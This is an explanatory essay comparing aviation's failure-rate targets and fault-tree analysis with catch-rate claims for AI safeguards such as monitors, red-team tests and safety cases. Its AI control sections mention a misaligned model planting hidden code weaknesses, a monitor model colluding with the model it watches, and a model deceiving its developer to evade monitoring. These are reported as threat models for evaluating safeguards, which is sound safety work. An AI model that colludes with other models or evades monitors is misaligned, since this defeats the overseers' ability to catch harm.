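# Failure-rate targets in aviation and numerical safety estimates for AI safeguards

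## What a numerical safety claim contains

A numerical safety claim is a statement of how often a system fails in a way that does harm. Civil aviation has used such claims for decades. Before a regulator certifies a new airliner, the manufacturer has to show, partly by calculation, that failures that could destroy it are extremely rare. More recently, companies that build advanced AI models have begun to produce their own figures, mostly about how reliably their safeguards detect a model doing something harmful.

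A typical claim from aviation is that a certain failure occurs less than once in a billion flight hours. A typical claim from AI, with an invented figure, is that the monitor caught 99% of red-team attempts, meaning that testers staged harmful acts and an automated check flagged 99% of them. The aviation figure is a rate over time and the AI figure is a proportion of attempts made by one particular adversary, so it is meaningless to say that one failure in a hundred is ten million times worse than one in a billion.

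To understand either number, a reader needs to know the event counted, the exposure (the amount of use over which failures are counted, such as hours flown or attempts made), the conditions assumed, and the confidence attached. The short versions above leave out almost everything about the conditions and the confidence.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

The terms of the aviation claim come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's advice to manufacturers on how to satisfy its safety rule for aircraft systems. The event is a catastrophic failure condition, one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. It is a state of the whole aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, and many different combinations of broken parts might lead to it. An airliner has many possible catastrophic failure conditions, and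 the billion-hour figure applies to each one separately, not to the overall chance of a crash.

The exposure is the total flight hours of every aircraft of the type. The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the predicted number of times the condition will occur during the entire life of all those aircraft, divided by the total hours they will fly. If a manufacturer expects to sell 2,000 aircraft that fly 60,000 hours each, the total is 120 million hours. At one failure per billion hours, the predicted number of failures is 0.12, so most likely the failure never happens to any of them. This fits the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable", the phrase in the rule, as a condition that nobody expects to occur in the total operational life of all airplanes of the type.

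Averaging risk over a whole flight can understate the danger of failures that matter only during a short phase, such as landing. Spreading the risk of a bad landing over ten hours of cruise, for example, would make it look ten times smaller. To prevent this, the FAA wants the probability per flight for such failures to be divided by one hour, however long the flight lasts.

The claim's conditions are that the manufacturer builds the aircraft to the approved design and that airlines fly and maintain it by approved procedures. The claim covers gusts, lightning and bird strikes. The FAA's definition of external events excludes "sabotage or other similar intentional acts", so the aviation number applies only when nobody is trying to cause the failure.

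The confidence is looser than a figure of one in a billion suggests. The FAA acknowledges that data on how often components fail are rarely precise enough for accurate estimates, so the official wording is "on the order of" one in a billion. A calculated result up to three times higher can still pass. The FAA treats a good result as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" that a design complies.

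### Reading very small numbers

Engineers write these figures in scientific notation, where the small raised number, or exponent, gives the number of decimal places. One in a hundred, or 1%, is 10⁻², and one in a billion is 10⁻⁹. Lowering the exponent by one makes the event ten times rarer, so 10⁻⁹ is a hundred times rarer than 10⁻⁷, although the two look similar. The figures for the FAA's probability terms are a factor of a hundred apart, and each term covers the range from the figure in its own row down to the figure in the next.

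| Rate per flight hour | FAA term | As a share of time | One aircraft flying without pause would meet it about once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | Probable | One second in 17 minutes | 6 weeks |
| 10⁻⁵ | Remote | One second in 28 hours | 11 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | Extremely remote | One second in 116 days | 1,100 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | Extremely improbable | One second in 32 years | 114,000 years |

The last column is only a way of picturing the rate. No aircraft flies for 114,000 years, and a thousand aircraft flying at once accumulate a thousand flight hours every hour.

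### Ninety-nine per cent of red-team attempts

The AI claim comes from a line of work called AI control. Researchers in this area study whether the safeguards around a model would prevent harm even if the model were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers did not intend. They do not need to establish whether the model is misaligned.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes several layers of safeguards: sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment), mechanisms that block actions, and monitoring. A monitor is a person or automated system that reviews a model's actions or written reasoning and flags any that look harmful. The monitor is often itself an AI model.

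In a red-team evaluation of such safeguards, people or models play the adversary and try to cause a simulated harm while the safeguards are running. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any systematic search for vulnerabilities or ways to misuse a system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes the narrower version used in AI control, in which a human red team controls every model the developer does not trust and tries to bring about a safety violation. If the model under test is a coding assistant, the red team might have it plant a hidden weakness in the code it writes, while a defending team tries to find the weakness, perhaps with the help of a less capable model. The testers supply the bad behaviour themselves because a real misaligned model might misbehave only once a year, or only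 when the stakes were high.

The four parts of the 99% claim look quite different from those of the aviation claim. The event is a harmful attempt that the monitor failed to flag. This is much less serious than a catastrophe, since the harm was simulated and in real use another safeguard might have stopped it. It is also less clear-cut than a crash, because someone has to decide what counts as one attempt and whether a flag that arrives an hour after the act counts as a catch.

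The exposure is a number of attempts, with no clock running at all.

The meaning of the figure depends mostly on the conditions of the test. The figure applies to one red team, with its own skill, time and knowledge of the safeguards, working on one set of tasks. It also applies to only one setting of the monitor, which matters because a monitor that flags everything catches 100% of attempts but is useless. It covers only activity that the monitor examines, so it excludes any work that the developer leaves unmonitored. The Google DeepMind paper adds that the designers of such a test must justify which models they trust and what they allow each team to do. If the monitor is itself a misaligned model, it might collude with the model it watches, and the test result would then no longer apply.

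Confidence in a measured catch rate depends first on the number of attempts tested, which the percentage doesn't show. A monitor that caught 99 of 100 attempts has the same measured rate as one that caught 9,900 of 10,000, but the smaller test is compatible with a much lower true rate.

In 2026 OpenAI replayed a small set of internal environments in which one of its models had earlier pursued misaligned actions, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and reviewers judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. This is useful evidence that the new system improved on the old one, but it omits what a reader would need to calculate a miss rate (the share of harmful attempts that get through): the number of actions replayed, the number missed and the level of suspicion at which the monitor raised an alarm. Even with those figures,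 the rate would describe situations that OpenAI picked because the model had misbehaved in them. That is a sensible way to check a fix, but those situations are a poor sample of everyday use.

### Rates and proportions

Multiplying a failure rate per flight hour by the hours flown gives the expected number of failures. A probability per attempt has to be multiplied by the number of attempts instead. Converting between the two requires knowing how many attempts occur per hour.

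The number of harmful attempts that get past a monitor depends on how often the model makes them, as well as on the monitor's miss rate. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of harmful attempts, and AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, work for a million hours. If the agents make one harmful attempt in that time, the expected number of misses is 0.01. If they make one every ten hours, they make 100,000 attempts and the monitor misses about 1,000. A red team can't measure how often the agents make harmful attempts, because it attacks when asked to.

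Aviation also has figures of this second kind. A fire extinguisher in a cargo hold goes unused on almost every flight, so its reliability matters only when there is a fire. For such protective systems, the FAA considers the chance that the protection fails together with the chance of the event it protects against. A monitor is more like the extinguisher than the aircraft, so a 1% miss rate should be compared with the chance that an extinguisher fails when needed. If fires were already rare, engineers would not require that chance alone to be as low as one in a billion.

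Rates can mislead in their own way when the units differ. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketched what a safety target for an advanced AI system might look like, and put the limit of acceptable risk at a probability of 10⁻⁷ per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. They offered the figure purely as an illustration. Beside aviation's 10⁻⁹ it looks a hundred times laxer. But the AI figure covers a whole system for a whole year, while the aviation figure covers a single aircraft for a single hour. A fleet that flies ten million hours a year at 10⁻⁹ per hour has a 1% chance each year of meeting that one failure condition, which is 100,000 times the yearly probability in the AI sketch. (The deaths differ too, of course: two or more in one case, a thousand or more in the other.)

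### Targets, predictions and measurements

The same figure can also be a target, a prediction or a measured result, and people switch between these meanings without noticing. A target is a decision about how much risk is acceptable, such as one in a billion flight hours or Buhl and colleagues' 10⁻⁷ per year. A prediction comes from analysis. The manufacturer calculates from the design and from data on its parts that the failure should occur, say, 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per flight hour, a rate nobody has observed. A measured result is the number of events divided by the exposure over which they happened.

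When a manufacturer applies for certification, it compares a predicted failure rate with a target rate. The actual rate is measured later, if at all, from the fleet's service record.

The AI claim, by contrast, starts with a measurement. The 99% accurately describes how the monitor performed in a red-team test. A developer who relies on it to say that the monitor will catch 99% of harmful acts in real use is making a prediction, and the reliability of that prediction depends on how closely the red team resembles whatever the monitor will face. Performance in real use is hard to measure because the monitor does not report the acts it misses. In 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour its monitoring misses in open-ended real-world traffic, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site.

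The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities for AI safety, describes the assessment of loss-of-control risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". It adds that structured risk analysis methods, long established in nuclear safety and aircraft flight control, are not yet widely used for AI.

### The argument around the number

No single figure shows that a system is safe, so the figure needs a supporting argument, usually called a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into its scope (the system and setting to which it applies), its objectives (what "safe enough" means), its arguments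 and its evidence. The system is assumed to be unsafe until someone shows otherwise. A target of one failure in a billion flight hours is an objective, while a test in which safeguards stop 99% of red-team attempts is evidence, and a safety case needs an argument that connects its evidence to its objectives.

Developers have begun to write such arguments for AI. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. The 60-page report took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and covered nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new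 level of capability brings unforeseen behaviour.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think that the AI versions have so far adopted the name more than the practice. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". On this view, a high catch rate in a test just before release is late and rather weak evidence.

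Whether numerical safety estimates for AI safeguards could withstand the scrutiny aviation gives its own depends on the work behind them. The first steps are to set a target, analyse the design to predict whether it meets the target, and find out how low a failure rate testing can demonstrate. Design errors and deliberate attacks need separate treatment because they have no known rate. For AI, the next step is to estimate how often monitoring misses a misbehaving model and combine that miss rate with the probabilities of everything else that has to go wrong before anyone is harmed. The last steps are to judge how much confidence the whole argument deserves and to check the estimate against what happens in service.

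## How the one-in-a-billion target was set, and why AI has no agreed equivalent

Regulators derived aviation's one-in-a-billion target from accident statistics, some rounding and one assumption they admitted was arbitrary. They wrote down their reasoning, so anyone can check the steps and try applying them to AI.

### Why aviation wanted a number

Airliners flew for decades without a numerical failure-rate target. Early airworthiness rules specified design details, such as guarding a chain sprocket so that the chain could not jam. In *Is it Safe?*, Tye and Lloyd (1981) recalled that the older rules specified no failure rates and instead required duplicate or standby systems "in a somewhat arbitrary fashion".

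Rules that listed required parts worked while aircraft systems were simple and separate. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, dates the move away from them to the early 1960s, when automatic landing arrived. An automatic landing system depends on many other parts of the aircraft, and a list of required parts can't show that the combination is safe. Regulators began instead to specify the level of safety they expected, and left manufacturers to demonstrate it by analysis and tests. Concorde, whose systems were even more complex, sped up the change.

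### The derivation, step by step

The FAA traces the figures to the British authorities who certified Concorde. In the 1960s they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them. Systems therefore caused about one severe accident per ten million flight hours, and the authorities reasoned that the systems on a new aircraft should cause no more than that.

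A limit on the total is awkward to apply, because nobody can tell whether a design meets it until someone has analysed every system and added up the results. The British found this "onerous and somewhat impractical". They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the total:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all systems together

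10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each condition

This reasoning went into the general British airworthiness requirements, and the FAA adopted most of it in its first circular on the subject, in 1982. The European counterpart of the FAA advice gives the same derivation but describes the hundred more frankly, as a number "assumed, arbitrarily". The word "arbitrarily" was still in the 2007 European text that Daniels (2024) quoted to fellow safety engineers in a mailing-list post, *Difference between software reliability and astrology*.

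| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents | 1 per million flight hours | Accident records, rounded to a power of ten |
| Share caused by aircraft systems | 10% | A rough estimate from past accidents |
| Limit for all systems in a new design | 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | A policy that new aircraft should be no worse than old ones |
| Number of catastrophic failure conditions | 100 | An arbitrary assumption |
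| Limit for each condition | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | A convention of equal shares |

Only the top two rows are based on data, and the data are imprecise. Vincent puts the accident rate in the 1970s at roughly four per million hours, counting all causes worldwide. On that baseline, systems caused four accidents per ten million hours, so Vincent presents 10⁻⁷ as a deliberate improvement on the existing rate, while the official texts present it as matching that rate. Both accounts arrive at the same round number, which suggests that the statistics only loosely constrained the choice.

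The assumption that there are a hundred failure conditions matters more. The limit for each would have been 10⁻⁸ with ten conditions and 10⁻¹⁰ with a thousand. Dividing the risk equally among the conditions is also a convenience, since some failures are much harder to prevent than others.

The FAA no longer relies on the derivation. It keeps the Concorde values because it judges from service experience that aircraft designed with them are acceptably safe, provided designers also follow other rules, including one that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. It says the values are not accident-rate goals. A manufacturer does not meet the requirement by calculating 10⁻⁹ for a failure that experience shows can happen.

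### The same figure from the life of a fleet

Another derivation of 10⁻⁹ starts from the phrase "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects the event in the life of all aircraft of a type. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, imagines 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total. He supposes that hazard analysis finds ten potentially catastrophic failures in each of ten subsystems. If none of these hundred failures is to occur in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of only about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

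Two years later, Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, presented this route alongside the one from accident rates and cited the same book for both, Lloyd and Tye's *Systematic Safety*, which the Civil Aviation Authority published in London in 1982. The book is long out of print, but Ladkin (2024), in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, quotes the relevant passage. Lloyd and Tye began with 10⁻⁹ and multiplied it by a hundred conditions to get 10⁻⁷. At that rate, they observed, a fleet of 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year might meet one of those conditions "once in 30 odd years", which they thought close to "virtually never". In that passage, the fleet calculation was a check on a figure the rules already contained, whereas Rushby used it to explain where the figure comes from.

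This sanity check is rather forgiving. If the expected number of catastrophes over the fleet's life is one, and they occur at random, the chance of at least one is about 63%. The check works better for a single failure condition, which has about a 1% chance of ever occurring.

It also depends on the size of the fleet. Ladkin puts deliveries of the Boeing 737 at between 11,000 and 12,000. Ten thousand aircraft flying on Lloyd and Tye's schedule would accumulate almost a billion hours. In that time, a condition at exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour would occur about once, and a hundred such conditions would cause about a hundred catastrophes. For "virtually never" to keep its original meaning in a fleet that large, the limit would have to be 10⁻¹¹. Regulators have not changed the limit. As Rushby points out, today's aircraft have a better safety record than the calculation assumes, so presumably most conditions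 are much less likely than the limit allows, or there are fewer than a hundred of them.

### The full scale

The catastrophic limit is one end of a scale on which worse failures have to be rarer. The FAA's current version has five classes.

| Class | Typical effects | Highest permitted rate, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ |
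| Major | Significantly smaller margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | About 10⁻⁹ |

The hundredfold steps between the classes are conventions too, as nobody has shown that a catastrophic failure is a hundred times worse than a hazardous one. For minor failures, the FAA requires no calculation and accepts normal industry practice. The classes have also changed over time. The British had a hazardous class from the Concorde era onward, but the FAA's 1982 circular used only three classes, and the agency added "hazardous" to its rule only in August 2024.

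A manufacturer can use a scale like this, but not a single limit, to decide how much effort to spend on failures that fall short of disaster. Those are the failures that occur in service and that engineers can learn from.

### Other regulators, other numbers

Aviation regulators do not all use the same target, so it does not follow from the nature of aircraft. *Design Safety Targets*, a regulation from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, sets the limit for losing a military aircraft to a technical fault at one in a million per flying hour.

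The military figure is cumulative, covering all technical faults together, so it should be compared with the civil total of 10⁻⁷ rather than with 10⁻⁹, which makes it look a thousand times looser. It is about ten times looser than the civil total, or a little less, since it includes structural failures that the civil total for systems leaves out. When the Ministry of Defence operates an unmodified civil type, the civil target applies. The ministry therefore works to two targets, and the difference between them is related to what the aircraft are for.

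The spread is much wider across industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of the yearly probabilities that regulators accept for an accident killing 1,000 people. The British figure for transporting dangerous substances is 10⁻⁶, while the Swiss figure for fixed installations and tunnels is 10⁻¹¹, which is 100,000 times stricter. Koessler et al. found that most regulators seem to have copied their thresholds from other industries or countries, and that few have systematically weighed costs against benefits.

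American regulators of rocket launches did the reverse of aviation's division by a hundred. To simplify licensing, they replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for flying debris, toxic release and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total risk allowed barely changed, but a company could now trade one hazard against another.

### Trying the same steps on AI

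The aviation derivation starts with an accident rate. There is no such rate for the AI event that people fear most, because no misaligned model has escaped its developer's control and killed large numbers of people. Koessler and colleagues note that with so little incident data, estimates have to come from modelling and expert judgement, which are less reliable.

Expert estimates of the risk from AI are high and hard to trace. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compared insiders' one-in-ten warnings to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, takes such warnings very seriously. In PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, however, he could not say where the economist Daron Acemoglu's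 figure of 25% came from, except that it was a best guess. These estimates are informed people's beliefs about future systems, whereas the British could start from a rate based on accidents that had already happened.

The next step, requiring new designs to be no worse than old ones, needs an old design whose risk people already tolerate. Some AI risks have a similar baseline, though loss of control has none. Criminals attacked computers before AI could help them, for example, so a threshold could limit how much AI adds to that risk. But Koessler and colleagues note that it's unclear whether the baseline should include AI systems already in use, or those that competitors will soon release. If every company includes its rivals' future systems, each can use the others' recklessness to excuse its own.

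A target also needs a unit of exposure. Flight hours work because one hour in an airliner is much like another, but aviation uses other units where hours fit badly. The MAA, for example, assesses weapon releases per event. An AI target could be per year, per model, per task or per hour of agent work, and the choice greatly affects how strict the target is. If a developer's agents work a billion hours a year, Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of 10⁻⁷ per year is equivalent to 10⁻¹⁶ per agent-hour, and if the agents' workload doubles, the hourly limit has to halve. A fixed hourly limit would instead let the yearly risk grow in proportion to the hours worked.

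An hour is also a poor unit for measuring danger, because one agent may spend it formatting a spreadsheet and another editing the code that runs the developer's monitors. Koessler and colleagues think a twelve-month period might suit companies' planning cycles, but developing a biological weapon can take several years, so a yearly threshold could miss that harm.

Dividing the total requires a list of failure conditions. The figure of one hundred was arbitrary, but the conditions could be counted because an aircraft has a known, finite set of functions. A general-purpose model has no such set. Koessler and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to map every pathway to harm, and suggest starting with a few key scenarios. Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 took that approach with its nine representative pathways. This is a reasonable way to organise an investigation, but dividing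 a risk budget among the nine would leave none of it for pathways nobody had thought of.

A government could still choose a number for AI, as aviation regulators chose most of theirs. But aviation regulators could work with an arbitrary assumption of a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft because thousands of aircraft then flew for decades, and they would have seen from the accident record if the limit was too loose. A regulator who set too loose a limit for AI might not find out until a catastrophe happened.

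### A legal definition with no probability

Lawmakers have so far found it easier to define a catastrophe than to say how unlikely it must be. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, is the clearest example. *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, calls it the first legislation of its kind in the United States.

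The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers the risk that a frontier model (one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have done one of a few specified things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
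- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The definition is precise about severity but describes likelihood only as "foreseeable and material", with no rate, period or unit of exposure. Two developers could both put the chance of such an incident at one in 10,000 per year for the same model and still disagree about whether the risk was material.

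Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Each developer therefore sets its own thresholds, based on what a model can do. From 2027, a state department must recommend annual updates to the statute's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers, but it is not required to do so for the definition of catastrophic risk.

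SB 53 may eventually help supply the missing accident record. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. Most types of qualifying incident involve death or injury. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. From January 2027, the office must produce yearly anonymised summaries. These would provide a count of incidents but not a rate, because the statute doesn't require developers to report how many hours the models had run or how many tasks they had completed when the incidents occurred.

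### Proposals for a number

Koessler and colleagues compare thresholds based on training compute, capabilities and risk. Training compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, so they would use it to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Capabilities are a better guide, and developers can test for them. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm, which is what people care about, but it is only as good as the estimates used with it. When they wrote, in 2024, AI companies did not appear to have any clear risk thresholds. Sixteen companies had promised at that year's Seoul summit to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the wording let them use capabilities instead. Anthropic, for example, has since rated risks in words.

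They recommend using risk thresholds indirectly, to help set capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how particular capabilities could lead to harm, and use this to find the capability level at which the risk would be too high without further safeguards. In day-to-day decisions, it would rely mainly on the capability threshold. Until risk estimates become more reliable, they would inform the decision but not determine it.

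In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch reports that Russell would go further and require developers to show, before deployment, that the risk of losing control is below a strictly defined threshold, much as people accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk of a nuclear meltdown. Russell told PC Gamer that the acceptable range for human extinction would be "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". Koch compares this with the risk of an asteroid strike. Like the British reasoning, this comparison starts from a risk people already live with, but nobody chose to live with asteroids, and they bring no benefits to weigh against the danger.

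Russell's limit of one in 100 million is per year, but the insiders' warnings often cover a longer or unstated period. Spread over a decade, their one-in-ten risk is about 1% a year, which is a million times Russell's limit. Without that adjustment, the ratio would be ten million.

The proposed numbers are also inconsistent. Russell's limit for extinction is only ten times stricter than Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit for an event that kills a thousand people, although extinction would kill about eight million times as many. Aviation's limit for the loss of an airliner is already a hundred times stricter than its limit for an accident that kills a few people. Each AI proposal may be sensible by itself, but nobody has yet built a scale that relates them. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world*, Russell asked governments for something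 close to it, acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence". Politicians may act before such a scale exists. In September 2026 Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence, which would need no threshold.

Koessler and colleagues largely agree with Russell that nobody can yet estimate these risks well, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that a risk threshold therefore shouldn't decide whether a model goes ahead. Under Russell's proposal, a developer who can't produce a convincing estimate hasn't met the burden of proof and shouldn't deploy. Russell's rule is closer to how aviation treats a manufacturer. It would also make more depend on the estimate, and Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could use the uncertainty to arrive at whatever figure they need. They suggest involving outside assessors and splitting a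 risk into separate events, each judged by different people, so that no single assessor controls the result. Regulators might still have to make their own estimates.

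## Showing by analysis that an aircraft system meets the target

A manufacturer has to show that a new airliner meets the one-in-a-billion target before the type has carried a passenger, so it has to rely on analysis instead of an accident record. Engineers work out which failures would be catastrophic, trace each one back to the components that could cause it, and calculate how often those components will fail together. This process is called a system safety assessment. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to establish that failures which look unrelated are actually independent, and to account for failures that nobody notices.

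### From functions to failure conditions

Engineers start by listing the aircraft's functions, such as controlling its pitch or slowing down after landing. For each function, they ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked incorrectly. The FAA calls this a functional hazard assessment and advises manufacturers to do it early and update it as the design develops.

Losing a function can have very different consequences from having it malfunction. For example, a thrust reverser redirects an engine's thrust forward to slow the aircraft on the runway. If it fails to deploy after landing, the aircraft needs more room to stop, but if it deploys in flight, the crew can lose control. One piece of equipment can therefore have both a mild failure condition and a catastrophic one, and the catastrophic one is allowed to occur far less often.

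Thinking about functions also keeps the list of possible failures manageable. A system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction, may run on complicated software, but the FAA points out that its possible failures are just false alerts, misleading information and no prediction.

Engineers then put each failure condition into one of the five severity classes, which determines its highest permitted rate. They have to consider combinations, because several conditions that are minor or major on their own can be catastrophic together. They also have to judge how well the crew would cope with conditions such as smoke in the cockpit. No calculation can show that the list of conditions is complete. Engineers rely on experience to find them all, and the analysis includes no probability for any they miss.

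The severity class also determines how thorough the rest of the analysis must be. For a minor condition, a review of the design and its installation is usually enough. For a major one, the manufacturer can often point to the service record of a similar system. A catastrophic condition normally needs a detailed numerical analysis, unless the system is very simple and conventional.

### Building a fault tree

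For that analysis, engineers usually draw a fault tree for each catastrophic condition. The condition goes at the top, the events that could cause it go underneath, and the causes of those events go below them, until the branches end in failures of individual components. Where any one of several failures is enough to cause the event above, engineers add the probabilities. Where all of them have to occur, engineers multiply:

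P(A or B) ≈ P(A) + P(B)

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), if A and B are independent

Adding the probabilities double-counts the case where both failures happen, but the error is negligible when the probabilities are small. The condition for multiplying them, that the failures are independent, matters much more. Two failures are independent if one does not make the other more likely.

Suppose that an aircraft has two channels for controlling its pitch, that either can do the job alone, and that losing both would be catastrophic. Each channel needs a computer, which fails twice in 100,000 hours, and an actuator (the device that moves the control surface), which fails once in 100,000 hours. Losing either one disables the channel, so the channel fails at 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. On a one-hour flight, the probability of losing both channels is

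(3 × 10⁻⁵) × (3 × 10⁻⁵) = 9 × 10⁻¹⁰

or nine in ten billion, just within the target. The result depends on the length of the flight. In ten hours each channel is ten times as likely to fail, so losing both is a hundred times as likely. Spread over the ten hours, that is 9 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, nine times the target.

Engineers call a set of failures a minimal cut set if together they cause the condition and no smaller group of them would. This tree has four: both computers, both actuators, and either computer with the other channel's actuator. If a minimal cut set has only one member, a single failure can cause the catastrophe.

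Redundancy makes such low rates attainable because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. *Normalized Average Probability*, an article on the mathematics website MathPages, compares designs that all have the same chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single component would have to fail no more than once in ten billion hours. With two components, either of which can do the job, each can fail once in about 300,000 hours, and with three, once in 10,000. Service records can confirm a failure rate of once in 10,000 hours, but not once in ten billion. A manufacturer that uses redundant components can therefore check the failure rate of each one, but its estimate for the system also depends on the claim that the failures are independent.

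Engineers also work in the other direction, starting with each component and working out how its failure would affect the aircraft. This is no longer practical for every part of a modern microcircuit, so they often analyse larger units and compensate for the lost detail with pessimistic assumptions, such as assuming that every failure of a unit causes the condition of concern. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), fault trees and related methods have repeatedly uncovered weaknesses that some of the best safety experts had missed, and have shown that engineers need to consider accidents arising from several common and nearly harmless events.

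### Where the failure rates come from

Components tend to fail more often when they are new, because of manufacturing faults, and again when they are old, because of wear. The FAA asks for the steady failure rate between these periods, covering all causes of failure. Where possible, this rate should come from the service history of the same or similar components in a similar environment. Parts that wear out during the aircraft's life may need a deadline for replacement before their failure rate climbs.

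The FAA publishes accepted values for events outside the system. A fire in a cargo hold, for example, happens about 3.5 times in 100 million flight hours. At that rate, an extinguishing system could fail in one fire out of 35 and the combined probability would still meet the one-in-a-billion target. But the FAA also expects any single failure that disables the system to meet the limit for major failure conditions, about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

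Some of the published values are very uncertain. For flight conditions that call for a stall warning, the FAA lists both one in 100 flights, from in-service observation, and four in a million, from a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. These values differ by a factor of 2,500, though the higher one may include a deliberate margin.

These calculations do not include failure rates for people. The *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* counts human and software errors among the faults a tree can include, but the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew or maintenance errors. If specialists agree that a crew would recognise a warning and could respond without too much extra work, analysts assume that the crew responds correctly. This assumption proved wrong on the Boeing 737 MAX.

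Experts disagree even about the last step, which converts a probability per flight into a rate per flight hour. Engineers normally divide by the average length of a flight, but for failures confined to a short phase the FAA has them divide by one hour, so that a long cruise doesn't make the rate look lower. Suppose a system can cause a catastrophe only in the first half hour of a ten-hour flight, with a probability of 10⁻⁸ per flight. The usual division gives a rate of 10⁻⁹, which just meets the target, while the FAA's method gives 10⁻⁸, which doesn't.

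MathPages' *Quantifying Latent Risk*, whose author helped write the latest update to the industry's manual of assessment methods, argues that the FAA's step makes no sense. On this view, the target exists to limit deaths per passenger-mile, and aircraft on long flights take off less often per mile. Both positions are reasonable, but the choice of convention makes a tenfold difference, which is a good reason not to read much into a result that only just passes.

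### Failures that strike both channels

The figure of nine in ten billion for the two pitch channels assumed that their failures were independent. Suppose instead that 1% of failures have a cause that disables both channels at once. Such common-cause failures then occur at

0.01 × (3 × 10⁻⁵) = 3 × 10⁻⁷

per hour, or three in ten million, which is 300 times over the target. The coincidence of two separate failures, which was the whole of the original calculation, now makes up only about 0.3% of the total.

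Even if each channel became ten times more reliable, the common-cause part of the risk would still be 30 times too high. It would fall only by a factor of ten, while the independent part would fall by a factor of a hundred. Adding a third channel would not help if the same cause disabled it too.

The system stays within the target only if no more than about one failure in 300,000 affects both channels. Nobody could confirm that proportion by counting failures, because at the assumed rate the channels would have to run for a combined ten billion hours to produce 300,000 of them. Engineers instead look for causes that could make both channels fail, and try to remove them.

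The FAA describes three kinds of search:

- A zonal analysis goes through the aircraft area by area, looking for equipment installed so close together that one failure could damage its neighbours.
- A particular risk analysis takes an outside event, such as a bird strike, a burst tyre or a fire, and follows everything it could damage.
- A common mode analysis looks for shared weaknesses in things that engineers have assumed to be independent, such as a mistake in the specification, a manufacturing fault or the same maintenance error on both channels. (Identical software in both channels contains identical errors, for which aviation calculates no rate.)

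The FAA also lists less obvious connections, such as a sensor that supplies several systems or a protective device that shuts down more than one of them when it overheats.

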